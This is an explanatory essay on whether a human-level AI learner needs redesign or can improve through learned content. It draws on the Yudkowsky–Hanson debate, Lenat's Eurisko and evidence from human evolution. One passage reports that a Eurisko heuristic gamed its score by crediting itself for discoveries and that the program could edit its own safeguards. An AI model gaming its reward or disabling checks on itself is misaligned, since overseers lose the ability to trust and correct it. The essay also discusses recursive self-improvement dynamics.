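# Whether a human-level AI learner must be redesigned to keep improving, or can improve through what it learns

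## What does it mean to improve through learned content alone?

A machine that learns consists of a learning program and what that program has learned from experience. Researchers who think AI could one day far exceed human ability disagree about which of the two would have to improve. Some think a machine that learns as well as a capable person could reach that level by learning more, much as humanity has advanced with roughly the same brain. Others think people or the machine itself would have to rewrite the program.

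The division goes back to the beginnings of the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a computer to pass for a person in written conversation, and he estimated how long it would take to write the program by hand. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might finish in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so it should be easy to program. He expected its education to take about as much work as a human child's, which Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, put at less than one per cent of the labour of programming an adult mind directly.

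Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The experimenter has an advantage over nature, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to the structure that would fix it. The paper therefore describes two ways to get a better machine, teaching the same one more or building a different one. Faster hardware would be a third, but Turing thought the computers of 1950 were fast enough, since their parts were about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

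### Learned content, scale and redesign

The *learning machinery* of an AI system is the code that determines how it learns: the structure of its network, the rule that updates the network, the design of its memory, and the training signal that marks some results as better than others. *Learned content* is everything the machinery acquires from experience. In a neural network, much of it is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it also includes concepts, skills, notes, and tools that the system writes for itself. *Scale* means more parameters (a bigger network of the same design), more speed, more running time, or more copies, with the machinery unchanged. *Redesign* is a change to the machinery, whether made by people or by the AI. *Recursive self-improvement* is when an AI improves its own machinery and then uses the gain to improve it further.

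Every learner, even one with a small mechanism, has an *inductive bias*, a set of assumptions that makes it prefer some explanations of its data over others. For example, the design of a convolutional network, which is commonly used to recognise images, makes it easiest for the network to learn patterns that are local and look the same wherever in the picture they occur, though it still has to learn the patterns themselves. Much of the argument over redesign is about whether such a bias only slows learning in unfamiliar domains or prevents it.

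Hall distinguished speed from learning ability, because a slow computer can compute anything a fast one can, given enough time and memory. He calculated that, if computing kept getting cheaper at the rate of Moore's law, the software of the first human-level AI would run a thousand times faster than a person ten years later, on hardware of the same price. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall admitted that it is hard not to call such a machine more powerful than a human.

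Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, offers the most useful comparison for drawing the line between machinery and content in present-day AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI with the breadth of a human mind.) His example, a program that plays Pac-Man, compares with Turing's scheme as follows.

| | Child machine | Human being | AI system |
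|---|---|---|---|
| What does the learning | The child programme | The genome | The source code for training and running the model |
| The learning | Education and other experience | Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| The result | An adult mind | How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

Byrnes offered this analogy as an alternative to one in which training corresponds to evolution and the trained model to the newborn brain. The choice between them affects what counts as a redesign. If training resembles evolution, every large training run is a redesign, and AI has never improved in any other way. If it resembles growing up, a training run is a very long education, and redesign means editing the source code. At least for people, the sizes favour the second reading, because the genome holds less than a gigabyte and the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes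 later conceded that a count of synapses doesn't measure stored information, but still maintained that people learn almost all of what they know after birth.

The comparison is imperfect, as he stressed himself, because a person's learning algorithm never switches off. It changes what the person knows from second to second, and an adult without it would be an amnesiac. The weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, stayed fixed after training. Such a model can still use a textbook included in its input. This is *in-context learning*, the use of information in the current input without changing the weights. People do *continual learning*, which goes on after training, builds on what was learned before, and preserves old abilities. Neural networks can have trouble with this even when their weights are free to change. For example, they can suffer *loss of plasticity*, a decline in their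 ability to learn new things after long training.

### Learning ability and present knowledge

A *human-level learner* is a system that can learn any subject or job about as well as a capable person, given comparable experience. It doesn't need to know much at first. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar system in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great and eager student who knows very little, and sending it off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel contrasted this with the older definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, a system that can already do every job.

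A system can have knowledge without the ability to learn, or the ability to learn without knowledge of a particular subject. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) imagines an army of very fast artificial geniuses whose training included nothing about cryptocurrency. At first they can't answer questions about it, but after a day of reading and trying out the code, they understand it better than any expert. A reference library, by contrast, is full of answers but can't learn anything. We therefore can't infer much about learning ability from an exam result unless we also know how much preparation it took. A system that needed a million books to learn as much chemistry as a second-year student has not yet shown that it can learn as well as the student.

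Learning also includes what a mind works out for itself. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics even though nobody had given them new data. *Cultural accumulation* happens when each generation of learners starts from what the last one worked out.

None of this makes a human-level learner *universal*, meaning able to learn whatever any other learner can, given enough time and memory. Hall noted that even if people can eventually build an AI that is their equal, and that AI can build another equal, and so on, it does not follow that any of them could improve without limit.

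### Borderline cases

An update to the weights by the existing training code is the plain case of learned content. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, put the distinction into two equations:

x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t)), where U runs according to φ(t)

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

Here x is what the learner has acquired by round t, D is its experience in that round, and φ is the "improver", the process that turns experience into a better learner. The first equation describes ordinary learning. In the second, a revision R changes φ, and the next round uses the new version. If φ stays fixed, only x can grow. A robot that adjusts its grip after dropping things has changed x. If it detects that it has too little experience of objects slipping, changes how it gathers practice, and keeps that change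 for later training, it has changed φ.

An agent's notes are learned content too, no matter how many it adds. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists long-term memory among the things an agent can change by itself, along with its model, tools and architecture. The entries in that memory are content, but the code that stores and finds them is machinery, so replacing the retrieval system would be a redesign.

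Tools are harder to classify. A program that an AI writes to balance chemical equations is content, much as a slide rule is part of an engineer's equipment, not the engineer's brain. But a program can also determine what the AI practises next or how it scores its own attempts. Han and colleagues conclude that where weights, memory and code belong in the scheme depends on how they are used. On their test, a schedule of experiments that the AI writes and that steers its later training belongs to the improver.

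That test is too broad here. People who take courses in how to study learn faster afterwards. Byrnes considered this example and answered that learning always depends on what the learner has learned so far; even gradient descent, the standard rule for updating a network, takes a different step from a different starting point. If better study habits counted as redesign, every child who learned to read would have a redesigned brain, and we could learn nothing about fixed learners from human history. It makes more sense to draw the line at the code. A study habit or a plan of experiments is content if unchanged machinery acquired it and carries it out. A program that replaces the update rule, the memory design or the training signal is redesign, even if the AI wrote it as one more tool.

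Turing considered a version of the puzzle, asking how a machine's rules can change if they fully describe how it will react to whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules never change, and that learning alters rules of a "less pretentious kind", which are only temporarily valid. One of his examples is the rule that if one method has proved quicker than another, the slower one should not be used. The machine might arrive at such a rule by itself, from experience, and would then reason better on the same machinery.

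A new model can also learn from the old one's output. If the training code is the same, this is teaching, and the knowledge passed on is learned content, as it is between a master and an apprentice. If the new model is also bigger, scale is also a factor. If it has a new architecture, engineers have redesigned the learner but kept what the old model learned, so any improvement will have two causes that only a controlled comparison can separate. Changing the training code is entirely redesign, even if the AI needed years of learning to think of the change.

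Published surveys often divide the field differently, so their use of "self-improvement" is a poor guide here. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, separate improvements to a model's weights from improvements to its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Both categories include learned content. The survey's historical chapter reserves "true self-improvement" for systems that rewrite their own logic, heuristics or learning algorithms, and ranks the learning machines of the 1950s below them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) analyses agents with frozen weights and changeable code around them. It holds that frozen weights plausibly set an ultimate ceiling, but warns against treating them as proof that improvement will level off. Either new weights or a new architecture would lift that ceiling,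 so it does not apply to a learner whose unchanged training code can keep updating its weights.

### Necessary, faster, or going to happen anyway

"Will AI have to be redesigned?" combines three questions. Does a human-level learner need to be redesigned to become far more capable? Would redesigning it get it there sooner? Will someone redesign it regardless of the answers to the first two?

Whether an AI must be redesigned to keep improving is a different question from whether redesign would speed it up or whether anyone will redesign it. Suppose an AI that learns chemistry as well as a good student works through the textbooks, runs experiments and keeps the results, all with its code unchanged. If after thirty years it designs catalysts that no human chemist could have designed, redesign was unnecessary, even if a better update rule would have brought it to the same point in three years.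 If its owner installs the new rule in the first month because a rival is close behind, nobody can learn from this machine whether the old code would have been enough. If the old code instead stalls in the fifth year at a concept it cannot form however long it studies, redesign is necessary, but the owner may still avoid it for fear of damaging what the system already knows.

Some owners would accept a wait of thirty years. If the wait were thirty thousand years, calling redesign "unnecessary" would be true but useless, so a claim about necessity needs a goal and a time limit. The example also shows why AI companies' continued changes to their training code are only weak evidence that nothing else would have worked. The changes are good evidence that redesign will happen, and some evidence that it is worthwhile.

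The two main answers both draw on human history. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that one human brain design, without modification, produced farming, science, computers and rockets, and that one good AI design could likewise figure out whatever it needed to. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that throughout that history discoveries led to further discoveries while the brain's design stayed the same, and that an AI able to rewrite its own design would break this pattern. Byrnes accepts that an AI could also redesign itself and that this would speed up its progress, but he denies that the progress depends on it.

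## Why did Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about architecture and content?

Yudkowsky made this argument in 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a jump in which one AI improves, within weeks or even hours, until it is far more intelligent than anything else. He expected this to happen at some point, and Hanson did not. They disagreed about whether a mind's ability comes mostly from its architecture, meaning its basic design, or from its content, meaning the many particular things it knows and can do. Both cited AM and Eurisko, two programs that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written decades earlier, but they drew opposite lessons from them.

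### Rules that rewrite rules

AM appeared in 1976 and explored elementary mathematics. It started with some concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, rules of thumb about which concepts to examine and how to vary them. A short Lisp program defined each concept by testing whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets", for instance, checked that a thing was a set and all its members were sets. AM made new concepts by altering these programs. Replacing "set" with "list" gave it a definition of lists of lists, and it could then look for examples and conjectures. In this way it got from sets to arithmetic. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close "with amazingly simple methods to boot", but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

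When AM's discoveries dwindled, Lenat first thought that it lacked heuristics suited to the new fields it had uncovered, so in Eurisko he made heuristics another subject for the program to explore. Eurisko kept its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so one heuristic could examine and alter another, or itself, but for years the results were terrible.

Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gave a different explanation. AM had worked because Lisp happens to suit mathematics. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. As AM went on, its definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense. Heuristics had this problem from the start, since each consisted of an "if" part and a "then" part that could run to more than a page. Lenat split these into dozens of labelled slots, such as one for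 a quick test of relevance and one for what the rule prints when it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple changes began to yield good heuristics.

Eurisko could use one heuristic to change another. One of its general rules was to generalise any operator that had often succeeded. Heuristics are operators, so the rule applied to a heuristic called H12, and Eurisko replaced an "and" with an "or" in H12's quick test of relevance. The new version passed that test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It permanently kept one of these, which was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

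Eurisko's best-known success was in the war game Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the game, in which players design a fleet of ships within an imaginary budget of one trillion credits. Most players in the 1981 national tournament entered about twenty large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. It had spent some 1,300 hours of computer time on simulated battles, and Lenat went through its heuristics each morning to throw out the bad ones. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40, and thought that neither could have won alone.

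Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to the field. Lenat had also let Eurisko edit its own control code, hoping it would improve the code, but the edits always produced bugs. One new heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture turned up. Eurisko could also edit any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally added a small part of the code that it could not edit.

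Most of what Eurisko gained was therefore learned content, which Lenat's code acquired and carried out. But Eurisko also found a few small speed-ups to its code, and it came up with about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics, a modest redesign of its memory.

### Two lessons from Eurisko

Lenat decided that such programs needed knowledge. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, held that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding all had difficulty "scaling up" because they lacked a substantial base of knowledge about the world. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat stated as a general principle that to perform a complex task well, a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates. He planned for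 people to enter only a critical mass of knowledge by hand, after which the system would collect more by reading and machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s (Lenat 1995).

By then Lenat had blamed the trouble first on missing heuristics, then on a poor representation, then on missing knowledge. He may have been right each time, but nobody had separated the causes. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because no one had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and why it failed. AM and Eurisko are therefore weak evidence for any theory of why they stopped.

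Yudkowsky thought Eurisko was not intelligent enough to make use of its ability to modify itself. He admired the program and considered it in one sense more recursive than people, because it could alter even the rules by which it altered rules. But it made its changes blindly or by following some simple procedure. It lacked what he called insight, meaning knowledge of how a space of possibilities is laid out, which lets a searcher avoid trying them one at a time. He thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's life, because accumulating statements would not supply the missing ability.

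He illustrated the stall with an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose that such a compiler, run on itself, gets 20 per cent more done in the same time, and that it uses the extra time to find more optimisations. The second round brings the total gain to 24 per cent, the third to 24.8, and it levels off at 25. Each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before. If the first gain is g and every gain leads to a further one k times as large, then

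total gain = g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k), when k is less than 1.

If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Yudkowsky borrowed k from nuclear physics, where a very small difference in how many neutrons each neutron releases determines whether the reaction in a pile dies down or runs away. He thought Eurisko's k was below 1, but that a more intelligent program's might not be.

### The protected level

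In his chapter "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky distinguished five levels at which something can get better.

| Level | What it contains | In recent human history |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Particular problems, such as building a bridge | People solved ever more of them |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Grew, with each discovery helping the next |
| Metaknowledge | Ways of finding things out, such as science and mathematics | Grew, and made knowledge grow faster |
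| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, such as those that store memories | Roughly constant for ten thousand years |
| Metacognitive | Whatever designs those algorithms: natural selection for people, programmers for an AI | Roughly constant |

Knowledge and metaknowledge are learned content. The cognitive level is the learning machinery, and the metacognitive level is whatever does the redesigning. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected interpreter", comparing it to a program that runs other programs but cannot be altered by them. Science gives people methods of thinking, but the brain follows them as a computer follows a program's instructions. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, did not begin to reason by it automatically.

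Yudkowsky thought people greatly underrate the cognitive level, meaning the brain's design, because they can't observe it in themselves. They notice the facts they know and the methods they follow, and credit those instead. To see what the brain's design contributes, he suggested comparing people with chimpanzees, who gain nothing from being told to test their ideas by experiment.

Yudkowsky's argument for a break with the past starts from evolution. Natural selection worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years, without foresight and with roughly constant force. If good designs became much harder to find as brains improved, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also did not require a vastly bigger brain, since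 ours is only about three times the size expected for a primate of our size. Yudkowsky inferred that returns on the search for better brains did not diminish, at least up to the human level.

He estimated that once brains had reached that level and stopped changing much, knowledge grew exponentially or slightly faster. In a postscript, he was less sure that "exponential" describes knowledge as well as it describes the production of goods.

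In both periods, the products did little to improve the process that made them. Smarter apes did not make natural selection work better, and a better theory of gravity did not improve the physicist's brain. If someone asks an AI for a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, that is an ordinary programming problem, on the object level. But if the AI's own memory uses X, the AI can install its answer and take on the next problem with a better memory, so the object level has become the metacognitive level.

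Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who receives ten dollars a year and spends it has received an amount proportional to the time elapsed. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth:

y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, with the solution y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1.

Yudkowsky used the equation to show why past trends should not continue once there is a new feedback loop, though he did not think that solving such an equation could describe a real self-improving AI. A feedback loop need not produce rapid growth. Optimising compilers and Eurisko had feedback loops but soon levelled off, and a newly built AI would too if its programmers left it alone. They would have to keep improving it until it was good enough for its own changes to lead to further changes. Yudkowsky thought that it would then either stall or improve very quickly, because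 a moderate pace would require returns that diminish at just the right rate.

This last step is the most doubtful. Yudkowsky himself admitted that an intelligent designer might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. Evolution's record stops at the human level, so we can't use it to judge how hard the next improvement is.

The argument is also largely compatible with the view that redesign is unnecessary. If brains of a fixed design produced exponential growth in knowledge, a learner can evidently improve a great deal without redesign, and the feedback loop adds speed. The chimpanzee is the only case in the argument where redesign is necessary, because no amount of teaching will turn a chimpanzee into a scientist. To conclude that a human-level learner needs redesign, one would have to show that it too could never learn some things, and an argument about growth rates does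 not show this.

### Hanson's case for content

Hanson first tested the levels against history. If changes to the optimising process matter most, he reasoned, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than anything since, and writing and science should come next. But he counted three great accelerations, which came with humans, farming and industry, and they seemed similar in size. Writing can't have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote was of little help to farmers. He thought it more likely that people took up farming once they had accumulated enough small discoveries about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry without much effect. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a larger and denser economy.

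Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates and hadn't thought about farming. He would explain farming's effect on growth by the number of people it fed, since more people meant more minds at work. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that the next change at the higher levels would cause an acceleration if past ones had not. But none of the earlier changes let people edit their own neural circuits, so Hanson's evidence is about better methods of thinking, not better brains. It is harder to answer his other point, that being able to change one's own design does not bring the wisdom to change it well. Eurisko's attempts to edit its control code are an example.

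Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to interpret the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should build computer tools and use them to build better tools. His group produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals. The tools did not make the group radically more productive, even at making tools, and the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse does very little to improve its user's mind. He wrote that things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

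After a live debate in 2011, Hanson summed up his view in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that one AI could overtake the rest of the world only if there were undiscovered insights into the design of thinking in general, each powerful enough to help greatly in finding the next. He thought such insights were rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that ideas of wide scope are uncommon. An insight into intelligence would need an extremely wide scope, since intelligence covers nearly every mental task. Older AI researchers also told him that new architectures were almost always rearrangements of old ones. Most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

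He also cited Lenat's conclusion from Eurisko, but this is his weakest support because people had done so little to test it. His point about innovation is better founded, but nearly all the innovations in question are tools and techniques that people invented for others with the same brains as their own.

Hanson attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. Language let people pass on discoveries more precisely, and free hands and wider travels gave them more use for those discoveries. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, so our ancestors could have pulled far ahead without a great advance in brain architecture. Yet even on this account, language depends on something about the human brain that chimpanzees can't acquire by studying. Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagreed about how much the brain's design contributes beyond making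 language possible.

Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the vocabulary of the dispute, quotes at length from the 2011 debate, in which Hanson said that vast growth requires one "simply to have a big base". In his view, a mind is powerful because it contains many facts, routines and strategies. He had earlier compared minds to New York, where land is enormously valuable because of how the city is organised, although nobody understands at a deep level why it works so well. He expected minds to improve as cities do, gradually and through changes to details that depend on one another. He thought that superintelligent machines would exist one day, but that they would owe their abilities mainly to their content and computing power.

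### How the debate looks now

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most plainly about Cyc. In 2008 Hanson called its knowledge base spectacular in size and scope, and he expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky said that nearly all of this knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc would keep little beyond some counting and simple logic, because nothing in it connected the word "Paris" with a city. Hanson objected that a person whose every word became a random string couldn't hold a conversation either.

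Readers who have since compared the debate with how AI developed usually side with Yudkowsky on this point. The leading AI systems take nothing from Cyc. Hanson himself wrote in 2011 that Cyc still did not learn fast, and that it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

Hanson did better on other questions. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and he thought that with the right program, a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind of human intelligence. But the current era of AI began when researchers ran neural networks, an old idea, on much more powerful chips, although better algorithms have since contributed a great deal. Yudkowsky also expected rival AIs to differ so much in design that an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. They have largely converged on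 a single architecture, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech.

It is harder to judge who was right about the importance of human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a defeat for the view that accumulated content matters most. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models are much broader, and they learn from much of what people have written, which looks like the large base of content Hanson had in mind. But they learn all of it with one fairly simple program, and Yudkowsky has claimed this as support for his view, though his posts from the time of the debate contain no clear prediction of it.

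Both men can cite language models in support of their views because "content" in 2008 mostly meant knowledge entered by hand. As Issawiki points out, a learning program can be very simple while the model it produces is full of messy detail. Modern systems have a small amount of code and a vast amount of content, which comes from training. To show that architecture matters little, Hanson would have needed to show both that minds require a lot of content and that there is no master trick for acquiring it. Training a large network on text turned out to be a good part of such a trick, and it worked without the critical mass of hand-coded knowledge that Lenat had thought necessary. But developers also kept changing the training code, so we can't tell from this success how far any one version could have improved.

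Hanson used "architecture" for a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" for its small, modular ones. By that definition, a slightly better update rule could count as content even though it changes the learning machinery. So Hanson could be right that AI advances through thousands of small improvements, and a human-level learner might still need to be redesigned in thousands of small steps.

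## Did human knowledge grow without a change in the brain?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that human knowledge has grown enormously. Whether the brain stayed the same while it grew is less certain, and depends a good deal on the starting date. Yudkowsky called the brain's algorithms roughly constant for ten thousand years. Byrnes looks further back in *Foom & Doom 1*, writing that "not much evolution happened between us and chimps". Farming is about 12,000 years old, our species is about 300,000 years old, and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived more than six million years ago.

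### What apes do not learn from each other

Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build up knowledge, and have built up a little. According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), they learn to use tools from one another and may have done so for millions of years. But they have never invented anything like a bow and arrow.

One explanation is that people are more intelligent in general than other apes. Another is that people have a special talent for learning from others, and the rest of their lead comes from what they learn that way. To test these explanations against each other, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward as it moved or judging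 which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution after a demonstration.

The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. The chimpanzees were better than the children at adding quantities and at fetching a reward with a stick. On the social tasks the children got 74 per cent right and the apes between 33 and 36. These results count against a difference in general intelligence, which should have made the children better at everything.

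The social tasks probably favoured the children, because the apes had to interpret the gestures of a human experimenter and the children had already been talking for about a year. The two species tied on reasoning about objects, but that may not hold as the children grow up, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children, at two and a half, had years of brain development ahead. The results still suggest that the human advantage in learning from others appears early, before school could have produced it.

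In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups of apes, monkeys and children could build on their own discoveries. They made a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the apes and monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

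| | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children aged three and four, in eight groups | 2.5 hours per group | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees, in four groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys, one group of about twenty | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve all three stages in front of the others, but this helped very little. The children told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied each other's movements, and gave away stickers they had won 215 times. Every child who reached the third stage had been taught, had copied someone, or had been given stickers, while seven of the eight who solved no stage had no such help. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity explained why the children did better than the chimpanzees.

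The earlier experiment had not tested whether a child could solve the box alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for twenty minutes each, and some reached the last stage. The box therefore doesn't show that children learned anything one child couldn't work out alone, and many researchers consider such learning the mark of cumulative culture. Others count any gradual improvement that passes from one individual to the next, and by that looser definition some animals probably have cumulative culture too. The primatologist Victoria Horner said in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that cumulative culture is extremely rare in other species, if it exists at all, but that the data don't prove chimpanzees have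 none.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal traditions accumulate but argue that human culture is special because it is open-ended.

Human knowledge seems to have begun growing once learners crossed a threshold. If each generation of a species forgets about as much as it discovers, its knowledge will not grow, even over a million years. If an inherited change then makes its members slightly better at copying or teaching, so that each generation forgets a little less than it discovers, knowledge begins to grow. Their descendants eventually know vastly more than related species without the change. The change could be small and confined to social learning. Byrnes may therefore be right that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, but knowledge could not have grown as it did without that evolution. The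 species that might show where the threshold lay are all extinct and have left mostly bones and stone tools.

### Two readings of a rounder skull

Brains rarely fossilise, but a growing brain leaves its outline on the inside of the skull. A cast of the inside of the skull, called an endocast, shows the brain's size and outer shape. The oldest known skulls of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, held brains of around 1,400 millilitres, well within the range of people today. Neanderthal brains were as large, averaging 1,415 millilitres across the 25 adults in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*.

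The skull took longer to reach its modern shape. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* summarises a 2018 study in which Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared endocasts of different ages. The early ones were long and low, and only those younger than 35,000 years were as round as ours. The researchers placed the change between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, about when archaeologists see modern behaviour gradually emerging. The skull bulged over the parietal lobes, which are involved in planning, tool use and number, and over the cerebellum, which contributes to language as well as movement. In modern babies, the round shape develops within a few months around birth, a critical time for the wiring of the brain. The researchers therefore thought this early wiring had changed.

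An endocast can't show how a brain is organised inside. One of the three researchers acknowledged this in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, published by Springer Nature Research Communities, and added that a change in the shape of these regions does not necessarily mean their functions changed.

Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, attribute the change to the face. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood, which changes the shape of the braincase. If early brains were different, early children's endocasts should have been different too. The researchers digitally restored the skull of a child of six or seven who died at Herto, Ethiopia, 160,000 years ago. They compared this child and two slightly later ones from Israel with modern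 children and found no significant difference, although adults from the same period did differ from modern adults. They concluded that the human brain has not evolved substantially for 200,000 years.

Neubauer and his colleagues had already rejected the face as a cause because modern faces appeared long before round skulls. But the early faces that Zollikofer's group measured, though similar to ours in form, were much larger, so they could still have stretched the skull. The second study includes only three fossil children whose brains were still growing, all near the edge of the modern range. With so few, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

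Geneticists have also studied this question in living people. In *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, Molz, Eising and colleagues (2024) scored brain scans of 33,951 adults on a line running from the average Neanderthal shape to the average modern one. They found 28 places in the genome where variants are associated with a rounder braincase. Roundness had a slight genetic correlation with reading and language skills (0.17), and they detected none with general cognitive performance. This is evidence against the idea that rounder skulls brought a general increase in intelligence, but it doesn't rule the idea out, because differences among living people may not reveal the effect of a change that all of them inherited.

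A change in the skull need not have been an improvement. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, models of random change and of long stability best fitted the history of the braincase, although researchers often assume that natural selection favoured larger brains because they gave greater abilities.

Skulls had reached their modern size and shape more than twenty thousand years before farming, whichever group is right about the face. For the period before that, the claim that the brain did not change is plausible but unproven.

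### Tasmania and the size of the group

If people 160,000 years ago had brains like ours, it is puzzling that they achieved so little for so long. Part of the usual explanation is that the cold, unstable climate of the last ice age would have made farming very hard. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the number of people who can learn from one another also matters. His main example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's 4,000 or so people used about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than mainland Australians used. Their ancestors had made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record around 3,500 years ago.

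In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but by luck or insight a few do better than their model. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average skill then changes in each generation by

change = −α + β(ln N + 0.577),

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill grows only if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, this comes to about 1,700 people. A harder skill has a larger α, so when a population shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours, it should lose its most complicated skills first and keep its simple ones. Nobody's brain needs to change for this to happen.

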